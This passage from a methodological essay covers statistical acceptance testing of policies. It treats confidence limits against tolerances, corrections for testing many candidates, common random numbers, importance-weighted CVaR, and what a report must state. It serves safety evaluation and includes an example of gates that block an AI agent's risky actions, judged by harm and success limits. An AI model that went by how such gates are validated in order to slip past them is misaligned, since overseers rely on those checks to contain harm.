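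Duffey lets an institution apply its thresholds either to point estimates or to confidence limits, as long as it declares which. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose the tolerance is 5%, the policy fails 5.1% of the time, and the test consists of 300 plain runs. If the threshold applies to the point estimate, the policy passes slightly more than half the time. If it applies to the exact 95% upper limit, the policy passes only with 8 or fewer failures, which happens less than 5% of the time. Policy B, which fails 2% of the time, meets this stricter standard in about 85% of tests, and the evaluator can raise that share by making more runs.

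With the same tolerance, policy B also passes on the weighted estimate in two rows of the earlier table, where the Bernstein limits are 2.5% and 3.0%. It would be rejected on its unweighted stress rate of 20%, but that rate is an upper bound ten times the true rate, so the rejection wouldn't show that the policy breaks the tolerance.

To show that a policy is unacceptable, the evaluator needs a *lower* confidence limit above the tolerance. Duffey's plain runs give a lower limit of 7.7% for policy A, while the upper limit for policy B is 2.1%. Duffey classifies A as inadmissible and B as admissible without stating a numerical tolerance, but any tolerance between 2.1% and 7.7% gives that result.

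When the tolerance lies between the lower and upper limits, the evidence doesn't justify either approving or refusing the policy. *agent-risk* gives an example with two gates that block an agent's risky actions and let it try again. Its rule, declared in advance, required a 95% upper limit on harm of at most 25% and a 95% lower limit on task success of at least 37%. Logs of the agent working without a gate only narrowed the harm rate to between 24.4% and 34.5% for the first gate, and between 10.0% and 45.1% for the second, so neither could be approved or refused. After new runs, started from the points where each gate would first have intervened, the second gate was approved and the first refused. Live tests gave the same decisions, with harm rates of 16.5% for the second gate and 28.8% for the first.

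If a policy must meet all of several requirements, each can be tested at an error probability of 5%, without dividing the 5% among them. This is because an unacceptable policy violates at least one requirement, and it passes the test for that requirement with probability at most 5%.

Testing several policies requires a correction. If a developer tests 20 unacceptable policies and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Vincent and colleagues stress the need for a correction when selecting the best of several candidates. The evaluator can divide δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, this raises the limit after 300 clean runs from 1% to 2%. Alternatively, the evaluator can use one set of runs to pick a candidate and a new set to compute its limit. The same problem arises when a developer changes a rejected policy and repeats the test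 until a version passes.

### Comparing two policies

Upper limits can't rank policies, because they depend on how much testing each policy received. A policy with no failures in 3,000 runs has a limit of 0.1%, and one with no failures in 300 runs has a limit of 1%, but the second may be safer. To compare policies, the evaluator has to estimate the difference between their failure rates.

Duffey recommends *common random numbers* for this. The evaluator puts both policies through the same scenarios, with the same random draws for events such as equipment faults. An unusually hard set of scenarios then affects both policies, and much of the sampling error cancels. The variance of the estimated difference is

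Var(p̂_A) + Var(p̂_B) − 2 Cov(p̂_A, p̂_B),

and shared scenarios usually make the covariance positive.

In the two-regime example, policy A fails whenever policy B does. When the policies share scenarios (common random numbers), their outcomes differ only if the system turns adverse at the second, third or fourth step, which happens 5.8% of the time. Sharing scenarios reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a factor of 1.7 compared with using separate ones. The reduction is larger for more similar policies. If two versions of a controller each fail once in 1,000 runs and have 90% of their failures in common, sharing scenarios reduces the variance tenfold.

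The evaluator can combine running both policies in the same scenarios with importance sampling. If the proposal changes only how scenarios are sampled, both policies' runs in a scenario have the same weight, and the estimated difference between the policies is the mean of that weight times the difference in outcomes. With the proposal of 0.2, the variance of the estimated difference between policies A and B is about 17 times lower than with separate plain runs.

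Plain runs also allow a simple exact test that uses only the scenarios in which exactly one policy fails. If there are five such scenarios and policy A fails in all of them, equally reliable policies would produce that result only once in 32 comparisons.

Common random numbers are harder to use when the agents behave differently. If one agent makes an extra request, every later draw may apply to a different event for the other agent. The evaluator can reduce this problem by giving each source of randomness, such as network faults or user replies, its own sequence. If the sequences still get out of step, the comparison remains unbiased, but sharing random numbers improves its precision less.

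### How severe the failures are

A failure rate counts a small collision and a fatal one equally. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) measures severity in the tail. At a level of 5%, it is the mean loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. Duffey defines loss as negative utility and reports a CVaR of 47.4 for policy A and 37.6 for policy B. Their average utilities are almost equal, at 8.75 and 8.87.

For policy A in the example, the system turns adverse at the first step in 2% of runs, with a loss of 50, and at the second step in 1.96%, with a loss of 46.8. The remaining 1.04% of the worst 5% have a loss of 43.6. The mean loss over that 5% is 47.4, as reported. The same calculation gives 37.6 for policy B. The reported figures follow the standard definition, which averages exactly the worst 5% of runs. Duffey's printed formula would give lower values, about 46.8 and 37.0, because it averages every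 run at or above the cutoff loss, and many runs have exactly that loss, so it includes more than 5% of them.

With importance sampling, the worst 5% has to mean 5% of ordinary outcomes and not 5% of the sampled runs. The evaluator sorts the runs from the highest loss down and adds up their weights, each divided by n, until the total reaches the level α. The loss at that point is the cutoff t, and

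CVaR = t + (1/(αn)) Σ w(xᵢ) (L(xᵢ) − t)⁺,

where (L − t)⁺ is the part of the loss above t. For policy A, t is 43.6.

Without the weights, the worst 5% of runs from the proposal all turn adverse at the first step, so the unweighted CVaR is 50 for policy A and 40 for policy B. Both values are conservative because losses under the proposal are *stochastically larger* than in ordinary use, meaning that the share of runs with a loss above any given threshold is at least as high. Every quantile of the loss is then at least as high too, and so is CVaR, which is an average of the highest quantiles.

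The unweighted CVaR can be lower than the CVaR in ordinary use even when the proposal has a higher failure rate. Suppose that in ordinary use 2% of runs end in a minor crash with a loss of 10 and 1% in a severe crash with a loss of 100. The CVaR at 5% is 24. A stress test that concentrates on parking might produce minor crashes in 20% of runs and severe ones in only 0.1%. The failure rate rises from 3% to about 20%, but the unweighted CVaR falls to 11.8. The unweighted CVaR at a single level would be an upper bound if the proposal had higher losses throughout the tail, but this test doesn't meet that condition.

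An upper confidence limit for CVaR also requires a known maximum loss, since an unseen catastrophe could raise the mean of the tail by any amount. Vincent and colleagues' limit assigns the maximum loss to a small share of the outcomes, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With Duffey's 200,000 runs, that share is 0.27%, and the 95% limits are about 47.8 for policy A and 37.9 for policy B. With 1,000 runs, the share is 3.9%, and the limit for policy A would typically be 50, which the evaluator already knew was its maximum loss.

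For weighted runs, the evaluator can choose t before the test and apply the empirical Bernstein limit to w(L − t)⁺. The true CVaR is the minimum over t of the formula's expected value, so any choice of t gives a valid upper limit, but a poor choice makes it loose. If nobody can name a maximum loss, the evaluator can cap losses at a stated value and report that the CVaR ignores the part of any loss above the cap.

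### What a report must state

A reader can check a decision about a policy only if the report includes:

- the exact failure event, the unit, and the base distribution, including which random parts of a run the evaluator varied and which stayed fixed
- the proposal distribution, how the evaluator chose it, and whether the runs used to choose it also count towards the estimate
- the number of runs and failures in each regime, with the regime's assumed share of ordinary use and the source of that share
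- whether the estimate is weighted and, if so, the largest possible weight and the reason no failing run can exceed it
- for an unweighted rate, the distribution it describes and the argument, if there is one, that it bounds the ordinary rate
- the upper confidence limit, the method behind it, its confidence level, and how the evaluator split the error probability
- the tolerance and the decision rule, with the date on which the institution set them, and the number of policies and versions tested
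- for CVaR, the level, the definition of loss, and the maximum or cap
- every assumption the limit needs about the simulator, the judge or the location of failures, and the evidence for it
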